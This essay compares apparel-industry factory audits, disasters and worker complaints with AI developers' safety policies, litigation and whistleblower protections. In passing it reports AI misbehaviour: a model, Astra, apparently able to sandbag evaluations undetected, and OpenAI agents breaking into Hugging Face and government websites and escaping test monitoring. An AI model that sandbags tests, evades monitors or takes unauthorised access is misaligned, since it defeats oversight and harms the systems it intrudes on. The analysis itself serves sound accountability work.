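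AI developers don't face quite the same legal restrictions on disclosure, but much of what an assessor would need to see concerns security weaknesses, trade secrets or dealings with governments. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to tell readers whether a redaction affects their conclusions. That would help only with material the evaluators had seen before the company cut it, not with records the company never showed them.

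## What changes when the harm has not yet happened?

A factory that pays a seamstress less than the legal minimum has already harmed her. She can say how much she is owed, an inspector can look for the shortfall in the wage records, and a brand that fixes the problem can show her next payslip as evidence. A locked fire exit, however, may hurt nobody for ten years until a fire breaks out one evening and hundreds of people die because they can't get out.

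Supplier codes covered both harms that were already happening and harms that might happen. AI safety policies deal almost entirely with harms that might happen, such as an AI-assisted attack that kills thousands of people. Apparel offers a guide to these too, although its best-known studies count things like wages and hours. Many brands also promised safe workplaces, and two disasters within eight months showed how their inspectors had dealt with dangers that had not yet killed anyone in those buildings.

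### What inspectors reported before the fire and the collapse

On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed more than 250 workers. Locked exits and barred windows trapped them, most of them on the top floor, where they had gone to collect their wages. According to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Fig Leaf for Fashion* (2019), the factory had been certified three weeks before the fire under SA8000, one of the strictest standards in the trade. RINA, an Italian inspection company, had overseen the audit.

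Social Accountability International, which owns the standard, commissioned its own inquiry. According to the nonprofit newsroom Type Investigations, the inquiry found that the auditors had missed or ignored many obvious dangers and accepted fire training records that were evidently fake. The factory also employed hundreds more people than RINA had recorded, and a smaller recorded workforce meant fewer days of inspection. RINA maintained that the factory had complied with the standard on the day of the audit.

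Kishore Sharfudeen, an auditor whom RINA fired from its Indian operation in 2010, had already told Social Accountability International that his colleagues undercounted workers to shorten inspections, and had sent it dozens of audit reports and internal messages. The organization cleared RINA in October 2011, eleven months before the fire. Sharfudeen's evidence came from India and could not have identified the Karachi factory, but the inquiry later found the same kind of undercounting there.

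Inspectors noticed more at Rana Plaza, which collapsed on 24 April 2013. Doorey (2025) recounts in *Lost in Translation* that Bureau Veritas, another inspection company, audited a factory there in 2011 and 2012 for Loblaw, Canada's largest retailer. The auditors reported 30 violations of Loblaw's supplier code, including that the factory could not produce a business licence. They also noted that a seventh storey was under construction and included photographs of illegally built floors in their report. But Loblaw had ordered a basic audit, which did not cover the building's structural safety, and it did not follow up on any of the 30 violations.

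TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company, described the construction quality as good in another audit in the building. OECD Watch, which tracks complaints against multinational companies, dates that audit to June 2012. ECCHR, a Berlin legal group that filed a complaint about the audit, accepts in *More for show than safety* that assessing the structure may not have been the auditors' job, but asks why, in that case, they praised it.

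Cracks appeared in the Rana Plaza building the day before it collapsed. Workers still had to come in the next morning to finish an order of 24,000 pairs of jeans, according to Apparel Insider's *Canadian court dismisses Rana Plaza class action*. The danger was not new to the industry, because two other Bangladeshi factory buildings had collapsed in similar circumstances, killing 65 workers in 2005 and 22 in 2006.

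Campaigners chose these cases because they ended in disaster, and a factory that an audit saved from fire would never make the news. The Multifabs factory in Bangladesh avoids part of that problem, because two sets of inspectors examined it before any disaster there. *Failing workers by design* (Miedema, 2019) reports that engineers from the Bangladesh Accord found 131 safety violations at the factory in 2014. A TÜV Rheinland auditor found nine safety issues in May 2016 and considered follow-up unnecessary. The factory had made repairs in between, so the two counts can't be compared fairly, but more than 40 of the engineers' findings were still uncorrected in August 2016.

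In July 2017 the factory's boiler exploded and killed 13 people. The Accord's engineers were competent and were backed by a binding agreement, but they looked only for the dangers on their list, and the Accord did not cover boilers. AI developers also work from lists. OpenAI tracks three abilities under its safety policy, and a danger from a fourth could go unexamined in the same way.

Social audits also missed harm that was already happening. Clean Clothes Campaign reports that more than 25 audits of the Hansae factory in Vietnam in 2015 failed to detect and deal with abuses including wage theft and forced overtime. But workers there went on strike twice, and an independent monitoring group then uncovered the violations. Workers who have already lost wages can point to that loss to correct a bad audit. The workers at Ali Enterprises may have known about the locked exits, but they had no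 such loss to point to until the fire.

### How much does a clean record prove?

Suppose a factory underpays 30 percent of its workers, and an inspector interviews 20 of them at random. Each interview has a 70 percent chance of turning up a worker with no complaint about pay, so the chance that all 20 do is 0.7 multiplied by itself 20 times. The chance of finding at least one underpaid worker is therefore:

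1 − 0.7^20 = 0.9992

If 30 percent of a factory's workers are underpaid, an inspector who interviews 20 workers has a greater than 99.9 percent chance of hearing from at least one who is underpaid. This assumes that the inspector chooses the workers and that they tell the truth, but factories often coach workers to lie. If only one underpaid worker in ten dares to speak, the chance falls to 46 percent, though the inspector can raise it to 95 percent by interviewing 100 workers.

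Suppose AI developers have released 60 frontier models and none has caused a catastrophe. If each release had a 4.9 percent chance of causing one, the chance of 60 clean releases in a row would be (1 − 0.049)^60, or about 5 percent. The clean record therefore rules out, with the usual 95 percent confidence, only risks above about 5 percent per release.

Developers would need about 3,000 releases without harm to show in the same way that the risk is below 1 in 1,000, which would take 50 years at 60 releases a year.

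| True risk per release | Chance that 60 releases all go well | Chance of at least one catastrophe in the next 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 94 percent | 6 percent |
| 1 in 100 | 55 percent | 45 percent |
| 1 in 20 | 5 percent | 95 percent |

A 1 percent risk of harm per release would be appalling, yet a developer running that risk would still be more likely than not to get through 60 releases without incident. If someone initially thought risks of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 were equally likely, 60 releases without harm would raise their confidence in the lower figure from 50 percent to only 63 percent.

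Even these weak conclusions depend on generous assumptions. The calculation assumes that every release carries the same risk, independently of the others. But developers build new models to be more capable than old ones, so the safety of last year's model is poor evidence about next year's. Safeguards may also improve, which would lower the risk. The calculation also assumes that someone would recognise a catastrophe and trace it to a model, and that any harm has had time to appear, though a person could still misuse a model a year after its release.

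Factory collapses are also rare, but the Accord's engineers did not have to wait for one. They could measure a column, calculate its load and say that it was too weak, because structural engineering has a well-tested theory of why buildings fall down. AI evaluators have no theory as good. They can measure how often a model finds flaws in software, but no accepted method converts that score into a probability that thousands of people will die. The lack of a good theory matters more than the rarity of the event, because with one a developer could show that a model was safe without 3,000 releases.

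### Following the rules and still being unsafe

Since nobody can count the catastrophes a policy prevented, outsiders mostly judge a developer by its procedure, asking whether it ran the tests, consulted the committee and published the report. Apparel companies could satisfy that kind of judgment while people were in danger. After Rana Plaza, victims sued Loblaw in Ontario for negligence. A judge dismissed the case in 2017 and, as Doorey recounts, commended Loblaw for its social responsibility programme, even though it had done nothing about the 30 violations.

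An AI developer can likewise follow its safety policy and still release a dangerous model, because it set a threshold too high or its tests missed something. OpenAI has admitted that when testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected. A company could run every required test on a model that behaved this way and still get the wrong answer.

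Suppose a safeguard cuts the risk of a release from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and a company skips it. Ninety-nine times out of a hundred nothing goes wrong, and the company can say the safeguard was unnecessary. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without required safeguards, no disaster followed. That outcome is consistent both with OpenAI's view that the model did not need them and with the view that OpenAI took a risk and was lucky. A factory that withholds wages cannot make a similar defence, because withholding them always leaves workers short of money.

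Uncertainty about the size of the risk also makes it easier to justify giving in to commercial pressure. In the earlier invented example, a two-month delay would cost a developer $400 million. If the delay removes a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, it is worth $1 billion to society, and the company should wait. If it removes a 1 in 10,000 chance, it is worth $100 million, and on these figures the company should go ahead. Nobody can tell from sixty clean releases which probability is right, so a company that wants to launch can sincerely believe the smaller one.

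### Do people care less about victims who do not exist yet?

Critics of a clothing brand could introduce the public to a particular worker. Psychologists have studied whether this makes people more generous, an idea they call the identifiable victim effect. In the best-known experiment, by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), participants could give a charity some of the $5 they had earned. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average. Those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14.

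Later work found a much smaller effect or none. Lee and Feeley (2016) combined 41 results in a meta-analysis and estimated a correlation of 0.05 between identifying the victim and people's willingness to help, so identification explained about a quarter of 1 percent of the variation in responses. The effect was clearest for a photograph of a single poor child. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated parts of the original research with about 1,000 people, using hypothetical donations, and found no effect. They also found signs that journals had mainly published positive results.

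So we shouldn't conclude much from AI's lack of a named victim like Rokia. These experiments also compared a named victim with unnamed people who were already suffering, and did not test concern for people who might be harmed by a future accident.

The history of Bangladesh suggests a simpler explanation. Brands seem to have acted because the disaster at Rana Plaza was so large and was linked to their own labels. They knew, or could have known, about the collapses of 2005 and 2006, but they signed the Accord only after 1,134 people had died at Rana Plaza. Few Western shoppers could have named any of the dead. AI developers have not yet faced a comparable disaster.

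### Who can sue over a catastrophe that may never happen?

American federal courts hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, meaning a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. A future injury can qualify, but the standard is strict. In the Supreme Court's *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they expected the government to intercept their calls with foreign contacts. Justice Alito, writing for five of the nine justices, held that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". He counted five events that would all have to occur before the government intercepted their calls, and called the chain speculative.

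The plaintiffs in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* had also spent money to avoid surveillance, such as on travel to speak to people in person. Alito wrote that they could not "manufacture standing" by spending money because they feared surveillance. In a footnote he acknowledged that the court had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm, but he thought the plaintiffs had not met that standard either. Breyer (2013), dissenting for the four justices in the minority, thought the interception was as likely as most future events that common sense predicts.

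Someone who sued an AI developer in federal court over a future pandemic would have to rely on a similar chain of possibilities. A model would have to be capable of helping make a biological weapon, a malicious person would have to get past its safeguards, the weapon would have to work, and the plaintiff would have to be among the victims. A safety engineer would not tolerate a 1 in 1,000 chance of mass death, but harm that unlikely is nowhere near "certainly impending".

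State courts set their own rules, and California's are easier for organisations to meet. Private plaintiffs under the state's Unfair Competition Law must still have lost money or property. *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc* (Evans, 2023), a unanimous state supreme court decision, held that an organisation can meet this test by diverting its staff. The doctors' association in that case estimated that its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours responding to an insurer's referral policy. Such spending counts if it serves a genuine mission that the organisation already had and is separate from the cost of suing.

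On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits used the same law to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They want a judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than the best they had on the day of filing, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). They also want to stop the companies from letting AI systems research more capable ones on their own. Such an order would apply even to a developer that had kept every promise in its safety policy.

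*Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other planned work. In federal court, *Clapper* would make that argument difficult, and the US Supreme Court tightened the federal rule in 2024, holding that a group cannot spend its way into standing. California's courts need not follow that rule, though the defendants may well ask them to. In California, the argument may be enough to get the nonprofits a hearing, but the companies can dispute whether the spending was real and whether it went on anything besides advocacy and the lawsuit.

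The plaintiffs fear human extinction, but the injury that would give them standing to sue is lost staff time. Even with standing, they would have to persuade a judge that the companies' conduct is unlawful. The court would also have to weigh a danger that experts cannot measure against an order that would freeze the most advanced work of five companies.

They do have one advantage over the Rana Plaza victims, who also sued American retailers. A Delaware court wrote that the retailers "could not be reasonably expected to take precautions against a building collapse", as Doorey recounts. AI companies would struggle to argue that a catastrophe was unforeseeable. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent.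 It also cites Anthropic's share-sale documents, in which the company warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

The Rana Plaza cases also show that victims may have no remedy even after the harm has happened. More than a thousand people died, but the Ontario and Delaware courts found that the retailers owed the workers no duty of care.

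Public officials do not have to show that they lost money. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT, and in September it asked a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, says the request was still pending in mid-November. OpenAI told Reuters that it had paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing. The filing may not have been the reason for the pause, because OpenAI had also just disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without permission.

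### Are the harms of 2026 the ones that the policies address?

By 2026 frontier AI had already caused some harm. Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs open their case with the Hugging Face break-in, then list an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database. Other lawsuits concern harm to users, including deaths. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility. Eight states sued the company in October 2026 over harm to its users.

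AI safety policies address only catastrophic risk, so a developer could comply fully with its policy while its product contributed to the deaths of individual users. These cases are much more like the familiar sweatshop scandals, with named victims, grieving families and a product that people recognise. They may show how a company behaves when it learns that it is hurting people, but they are poor evidence about whether it can contain a model that attacks computer systems.

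The break-ins are more directly relevant to the policies. They involved two of the dangers the policies cover, skill at cyberattack and loss of control, though they did far less damage than the policies define as catastrophic. Safety engineers in aviation and nuclear power study minor incidents of this sort because they are much more common than disasters.

Counting incidents is not enough, though, because the risk also depends on how likely each one is to escalate. California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged losing control of its agents more than 80 times. If each incident had a 1 in 10,000 chance of growing into a catastrophe, 80 of them would carry a total risk of about 0.8 percent. If the chance were 1 in 100, the total risk would be about 55 percent. Nobody knows which chance is closer to the truth.

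People can also draw the wrong lesson from a near miss. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley found that people who knew about a near miss made riskier choices than people who did not, because the harmless outcome made the danger seem smaller. Bangladesh's garment industry had warnings more serious than near misses. Brands had eight years after the 2005 collapse to ask whether their suppliers' buildings were sound, and cracks appeared in Rana Plaza the day before it collapsed. Rana Plaza served as a warning to the rest of the industry, but only after people in the building had died.

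AI developers responded faster in 2026. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. By the end of July, Anthropic had searched its own records and published similar incidents. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training, separate from the later pause that followed Florida's filing. The apparel record looks like too pessimistic a guide here, but the break-in had exposed OpenAI's own systems, whereas the collapse of a supplier's building did not damage a brand's own property.

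Agents that escape from test environments will probably do so many times with small consequences before an escape has large ones. Biological weapons may not give this kind of warning. Someone who uses a model to design one has every reason to keep it secret until it works, so developers may have to choose safeguards against that risk without a smaller accident to learn from.

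## Who inside an AI company would report a breach?

When a danger comes without small warnings, an employee may be the first to know that a developer has broken its safety policy, for example because a team skipped a test or a safeguard wasn't ready on launch day. Auditors and state lawyers usually arrive later, but an employee can speak up while the company can still change course.

In apparel, much of the information about breaches came from workers. A garment worker was well placed to supply it because she was a victim, a witness and a potential claimant. The violation took her wages or put her in danger, which gave her a reason to speak, and she was in the building every day to see it. She could also have a right to a remedy that she could pursue herself, for instance in a labour court or through a union, so she might gain something by speaking.

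At an AI developer, the witnesses to a breach, the people it puts at risk and the claimant are different people. Staff are the witnesses, but an AI safety policy protects the general public. A researcher in San Francisco is no more likely to die in an engineered pandemic than her neighbours, who know nothing about the company's tests. Under SB 53, the state Attorney General brings the claim. Nobody inside the company represents the people at risk the way unions represented garment workers under the Bangladesh Accord.

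AI staff also have money at stake. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation, and within a year the company's reported valuation had roughly doubled. A report that delays a launch could make the reporter and all her colleagues poorer. Garment workers also have reasons to keep quiet, and some told Transparentem they feared losing orders, but they often have a personal reason to speak up.

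Witnesses at an AI developer need a stronger conscience than witnesses at a factory, as some invented figures show. If a factory owes a seamstress $600 and a complaint has an even chance of recovering it, her expected gain from complaining is $300. If there is also a 20 percent chance that the factory will dismiss her, costing her $1,000 in pay before she finds other work, her expected loss is $200, so she still comes out ahead. An AI researcher who reports a skipped test recovers nothing. If reporting carries a 5 percent chance of losing her job and, with it, $2 million in shares that the company hasn't yet handed over, it costs her $100,000 on average. She will report only if preventing the harm is worth that much to her, as it surely is to some safety researchers.

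### What garment workers won by complaining

The Kukdong factory in Atlixco, Mexico, sewed sweatshirts with college logos for Nike and Reebok. Its workers objected to low pay, spoiled canteen food and a union they hadn't chosen. They boycotted the canteen in December 2000, and management then dismissed five supervisors who had supported them. On 9 January 2001 hundreds of workers stopped work and occupied the grounds. Riot police cleared them out two nights later, and some workers ended up in hospital.

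The workers complained to the Worker Rights Consortium, a monitoring group that students, universities and labour experts had founded the year before. It sent investigators to Mexico and published preliminary findings before the end of January. Universities had written labour standards into the licences that let Nike and Reebok use their logos, so the findings threatened the brands' contracts as well as their reputations. The factory took back most of the strikers. In September 2001 it signed an agreement with an independent union the workers had formed. Such agreements were very rare in Mexican export factories. The union won a pay rise the following year.

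The Kukdong workers were victims and witnesses from the start, but their complaint got results only when someone with influence over the brands took it up. People remember the case partly because it succeeded, while other workers who sacrificed as much gained less.

Carnegie Council's *Codes of Conduct Don't Work* (2000), written by an organiser for a New York workers' group, describes two cases in the city. In Brooklyn, workers sewing for Street Beat Sportswear had worked more than 137 hours in a single week and claimed almost $300,000 in unpaid wages and damages. Street Beat had signed two agreements with the US Department of Labor to use only law-abiding contractors, but the department told the workers it couldn't enforce them and asked the workers to settle for $58,000. They refused, sued and campaigned despite death threats, and eventually recovered their wages plus an additional sum.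 At a Manhattan factory making clothes for Donna Karan, a worker named Oi Kwan Lai exposed padlocked bathrooms and unpaid overtime, and others then came forward. By the organiser's account, the company responded by shutting the factory. The organiser was campaigning against both companies, so the paper gives only one side of these disputes.

The Bangladesh Accord tried to make it safer for workers to complain. They could report a safety problem directly to the Accord's staff, who would keep their names from the factory, and engineers could then inspect. A factory that punished a worker for complaining broke the programme's rules, and if it refused to remedy this, it could lose the business of every brand that had signed. By 2020 the Accord had received more than a thousand complaints. Its staff got some dismissed workers their jobs back, which an ordinary social audit could hardly have done.

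But many of the complaints concerned pay, dismissals or abuse unrelated to safety, which the Accord did not cover. When garment workers in the Ashulia district struck for higher wages in December 2016, factories dismissed at least 1,500 of them and police arrested dozens of workers and organisers. A worker could have strong protection for reporting a cracked column but almost none for asking for a raise. Whistleblower laws for AI similarly protect only certain people and certain kinds of disclosure.

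### OpenAI's exit agreements and the right to warn

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign a contract promising never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned because he doubted OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign even though his shares made up most of his family's wealth. After the story appeared, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the clause, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. The company then released former employees from the promise.

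In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter claiming a "right to warn" about advanced AI. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, and no law yet covered many of the risks that worried them. They asked companies to create an anonymous channel to their boards, regulators and an independent expert body, and not to punish staff who went public after other channels had failed.

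### Two warnings that changed nothing

Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times story republished by Business Standard, executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures in response.

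The two witnesses had identified the right problem and told people with the power to fix it. The obstacle was the release schedule, and schedule pressure is also the usual reason a factory manager ignores a complaint about overtime. The warning may look clearer in hindsight than it did then, since executives at a large company get many warnings and most come to nothing. But OpenAI's agents later escaped from just the kind of test the two had described.

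Outsiders learned of the emails only because someone showed them to reporters in September. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, sent to Altman on 29 October. They complained that OpenAI's 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Casar didn't mention the warnings. OpenAI said on 29 October that its new monitors, in a replay of the incident, had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead, but two employees had raised the problem months before it happened.

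### Why did OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers?

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, two days after its president signed the White House AI accord. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the break-in. Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's own inquiry, and Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which set out the evidence that a model is safe enough.

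OpenAI says it fired the three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct and several clear violations of its policies, but it gave no specifics and didn't link the dismissals to METR or to the break-in (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It later called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

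Constantin adds that OpenAI reportedly fired the researchers after checking their personal phones and finding that they had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Greenblatt was one of the three outsiders who investigated the break-in. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert.

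The researchers published their own account on 8 October in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, say that they never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They deny leaking a story about OpenAI's less easily monitored models to The Information, and point out that the article undermined their own work. Each also answers a particular charge:

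- Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. The investigation had no precedent, and OpenAI was still drafting its rules as he worked.
- Balesni was trying to get several companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't monitor. He says that he did this with the knowledge of board members and senior executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
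- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says that she asked the IT department to remove the access, that it failed to do so, and that when she opened a sensitive message by accident she told the executive within minutes.

Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in keeping model designs secret, and it had recent cause for concern because police had arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. If someone did leak a design, disappearing messages would destroy the evidence. But people who worry about surveillance also commonly use them, so their use alone doesn't prove a leak. OpenAI could strengthen its case by publishing a general description of what each person did, but it hasn't.

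In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article, Koch (2026) and two others who support AI whistleblowers argue that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then punished people for sharing it. That claim is too strong if the researchers did break a reasonable rule, but the dismissals can discourage other staff either way. An engineer who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't tell whether her next call to METR will get her fired, so her safest choice is not to call. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups, which the company could do without deciding who was right about October.

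Outside checks on AI developers depend on calls like these. If the staff who deal with evaluators become more guarded, an evaluator can keep the same formal access but learn less from it.

### Do resignations tell outsiders about breaches?

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and caring more about beating each other than about safety. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work. He added that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).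 Few garment workers could have publicly criticized their employer like this and expected to keep their jobs.

David Robinson left OpenAI a few weeks later, after three and a half years. He had written the safety reports for 12 of its launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He argued in The Atlantic that AI companies aren't being "nearly careful enough", and that OpenAI rushes from one launch to the next with too little care. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company "has thrived by trial and error", an approach he considers unsuitable for dangerous systems. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

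Neither man publicly accused his employer of breaking a particular clause of its safety policy. Robinson told NPR that OpenAI's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*), and he blamed that culture rather than a missing rule. He was in a good position to judge and may well be right. But a regulator can't fine a company for its culture under SB 53, and outsiders can't check his claim the way they could check a claim that a given test never took place.

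Confidentiality probably explains some of this vagueness. A former employee can safely say he is alarmed, but he may break his contract if he describes the test results that alarmed him. Resignations also leave fewer witnesses inside the company. Robinson wrote the kind of document in which critics say they have found breaches, and his successor may write more cautiously or know less.

### What does whistleblower law protect?

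SB 53 would have helped some of these people, but fewer than its reputation suggests. It forbids frontier developers from punishing covered employees for certain disclosures or adopting rules that prevent those disclosures. It defines covered employees as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That plainly includes a member of a safety team, but it may not include a programmer who happens to notice agents communicating on an unauthorised message board.

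A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025) explains that a catastrophic risk under the law is one where a model could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A researcher who thinks a chatbot is harming individual teenagers in separate incidents would have to rely on other laws.

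The employee may take her concern to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and report to their directors every quarter. If an employer retaliates, she can sue. Once she shows that her disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons.

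These are useful rights, but they don't cover disclosures to journalists, METR or Redwood Research. If OpenAI dismissed Korbak for how he talked to METR, SB 53 might not protect him, even though he was a safety employee discussing a dangerous incident with investigators his own company had invited. The three researchers also deny that they disclosed anything improperly, which makes it awkward for them to claim protection for a disclosure. The House Democrats called them "apparent whistleblowers", but in their own letter they describe people doing their jobs.

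SB 53 also doesn't require a company to act on a warning. The two employees who emailed executives may have been protected from retaliation, if they were covered employees and feared a danger serious enough to qualify under the law. That protection wouldn't have required anyone at OpenAI to add monitoring.

California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to a government agency or a superior. An ordinary engineer who believes her employer has lied about its safety framework can probably rely on it, but it doesn't protect her if the danger she reports is legal. The "right to warn" signatories described this gap in 2024, and SB 53 has closed it mainly for safety staff.

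| | California, SB 53 | European Union, Whistleblower Directive | US, AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants and suppliers' workers | Employees and contractors |
| What they may report | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Security lapses, violations of federal law, and failure to respond to a specific and substantial danger |
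| To whom | Attorney General, federal authorities, superiors, colleagues who can investigate | The company or public authorities; the public in limited cases | Federal authorities, Congress, superiors |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Applies to AI Act breaches since August 2026 | Introduced in May 2025 |

European protection is broader. In November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous online channel for people with a professional connection to a model developer, who can write in any official EU language. The EU's whistleblower directive also lets people go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. But protection from dismissal depends on each member state's employment law, so a researcher in San Francisco who sends the AI Office a tip will have trouble finding a European court that can reinstate her.

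Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with bipartisan support. It would protect contractors as well as employees, and would cover a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific and substantial danger. The two ignored emails fit that description fairly well. Neither chamber had voted on the bill by the end of 2025. In their October 2026 letter, the House Democrats asked Altman to promise personally not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information, but such a promise is much weaker than a statute.

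The least protected people in the United States include contractors, outside evaluators, and employees whose concerns are serious but fall short of a catastrophe. From January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish an anonymised yearly summary of what covered employees have reported, according to ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025). This will give outsiders a first idea of whether anyone uses the reporting channel. A low number of reports will be hard to interpret because it could mean that companies are behaving well or that staff are afraid to report.

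### Are AI staff better placed than garment workers?

AI staff are in most respects better placed to report a breach than garment workers. An experienced AI researcher who loses her job can usually find another, often at a rival, and may have enough savings not to need one. The $1,000 that the seamstress in the earlier example risked might have covered her rent and food for months. AI staff also have the attention of the press. Coxon reached 100 million people in a night by posting on social media, while Nike's customers heard of the Kukdong workers only after a strike, a police raid and the involvement of a network of American students.

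AI employees have also used their bargaining power. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, saying that he hadn't been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. I know of no garment factory where workers have reversed a leadership decision so quickly. But the employees used this power to overrule the board that was supposed to supervise Altman, while a large sale of employee shares was pending. Many of them no doubt believed that the board was wrong. The episode is good evidence that AI staff can make a company reverse a decision, but it offers little evidence that they would use that power to slow the company down.

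The "Pacing the Frontier" letter is evidence to the contrary. Korbak and colleagues count 394 OpenAI employees who signed it, asking for a mechanism that could delay their own products. But it was an easy letter to sign, because their employer endorsed it within hours. A harder test would be a public letter from several hundred employees opposing the release of a model their company had already announced.

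AI staff are in some ways in a weaker position than garment workers to report a breach. Hundreds of people could see a locked fire exit, so a manager couldn't easily work out who had complained about it. But only a handful may know that a dangerous-capability test went badly, so if the result reaches a regulator, the company can guess who sent it, whatever the law says about anonymity. Garment workers could also recruit the people at the next machines, who had the same grievance, whereas an AI researcher may first have to persuade her colleagues that there is a danger.

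Relying on the apparel record would therefore lead us to overestimate both the harm to AI staff who report a breach and the number who will report one. Highly paid staff can better withstand retaliation, but fewer of them have the relevant knowledge, and they gain nothing personally from a successful complaint. Better legal protection reduces the risk of reporting but doesn't add a personal incentive. Some whistleblower laws do so by paying rewards, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does for tips that lead to large fines, but SB 53 offers none.

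### Data labellers, the affected workforce in AI

AI's data labellers are a workforce much like apparel's. They write, sort and rate the examples from which models learn, and AI companies usually hire them through contractors, often in poorer countries. In January 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in Time that workers in Kenya had labelled descriptions of murder, torture and child sexual abuse so that OpenAI could build a filter for such material. Their employer, a contractor called Sama, paid them about $1.32 to $2 an hour after tax, while OpenAI's contracts set Sama's rate at $12.50 an hour. Several workers described lasting psychological harm. OpenAI said that Sama was responsible for the workers' pay and mental health care, which is roughly what clothing brands said about their factories in the 1990s.

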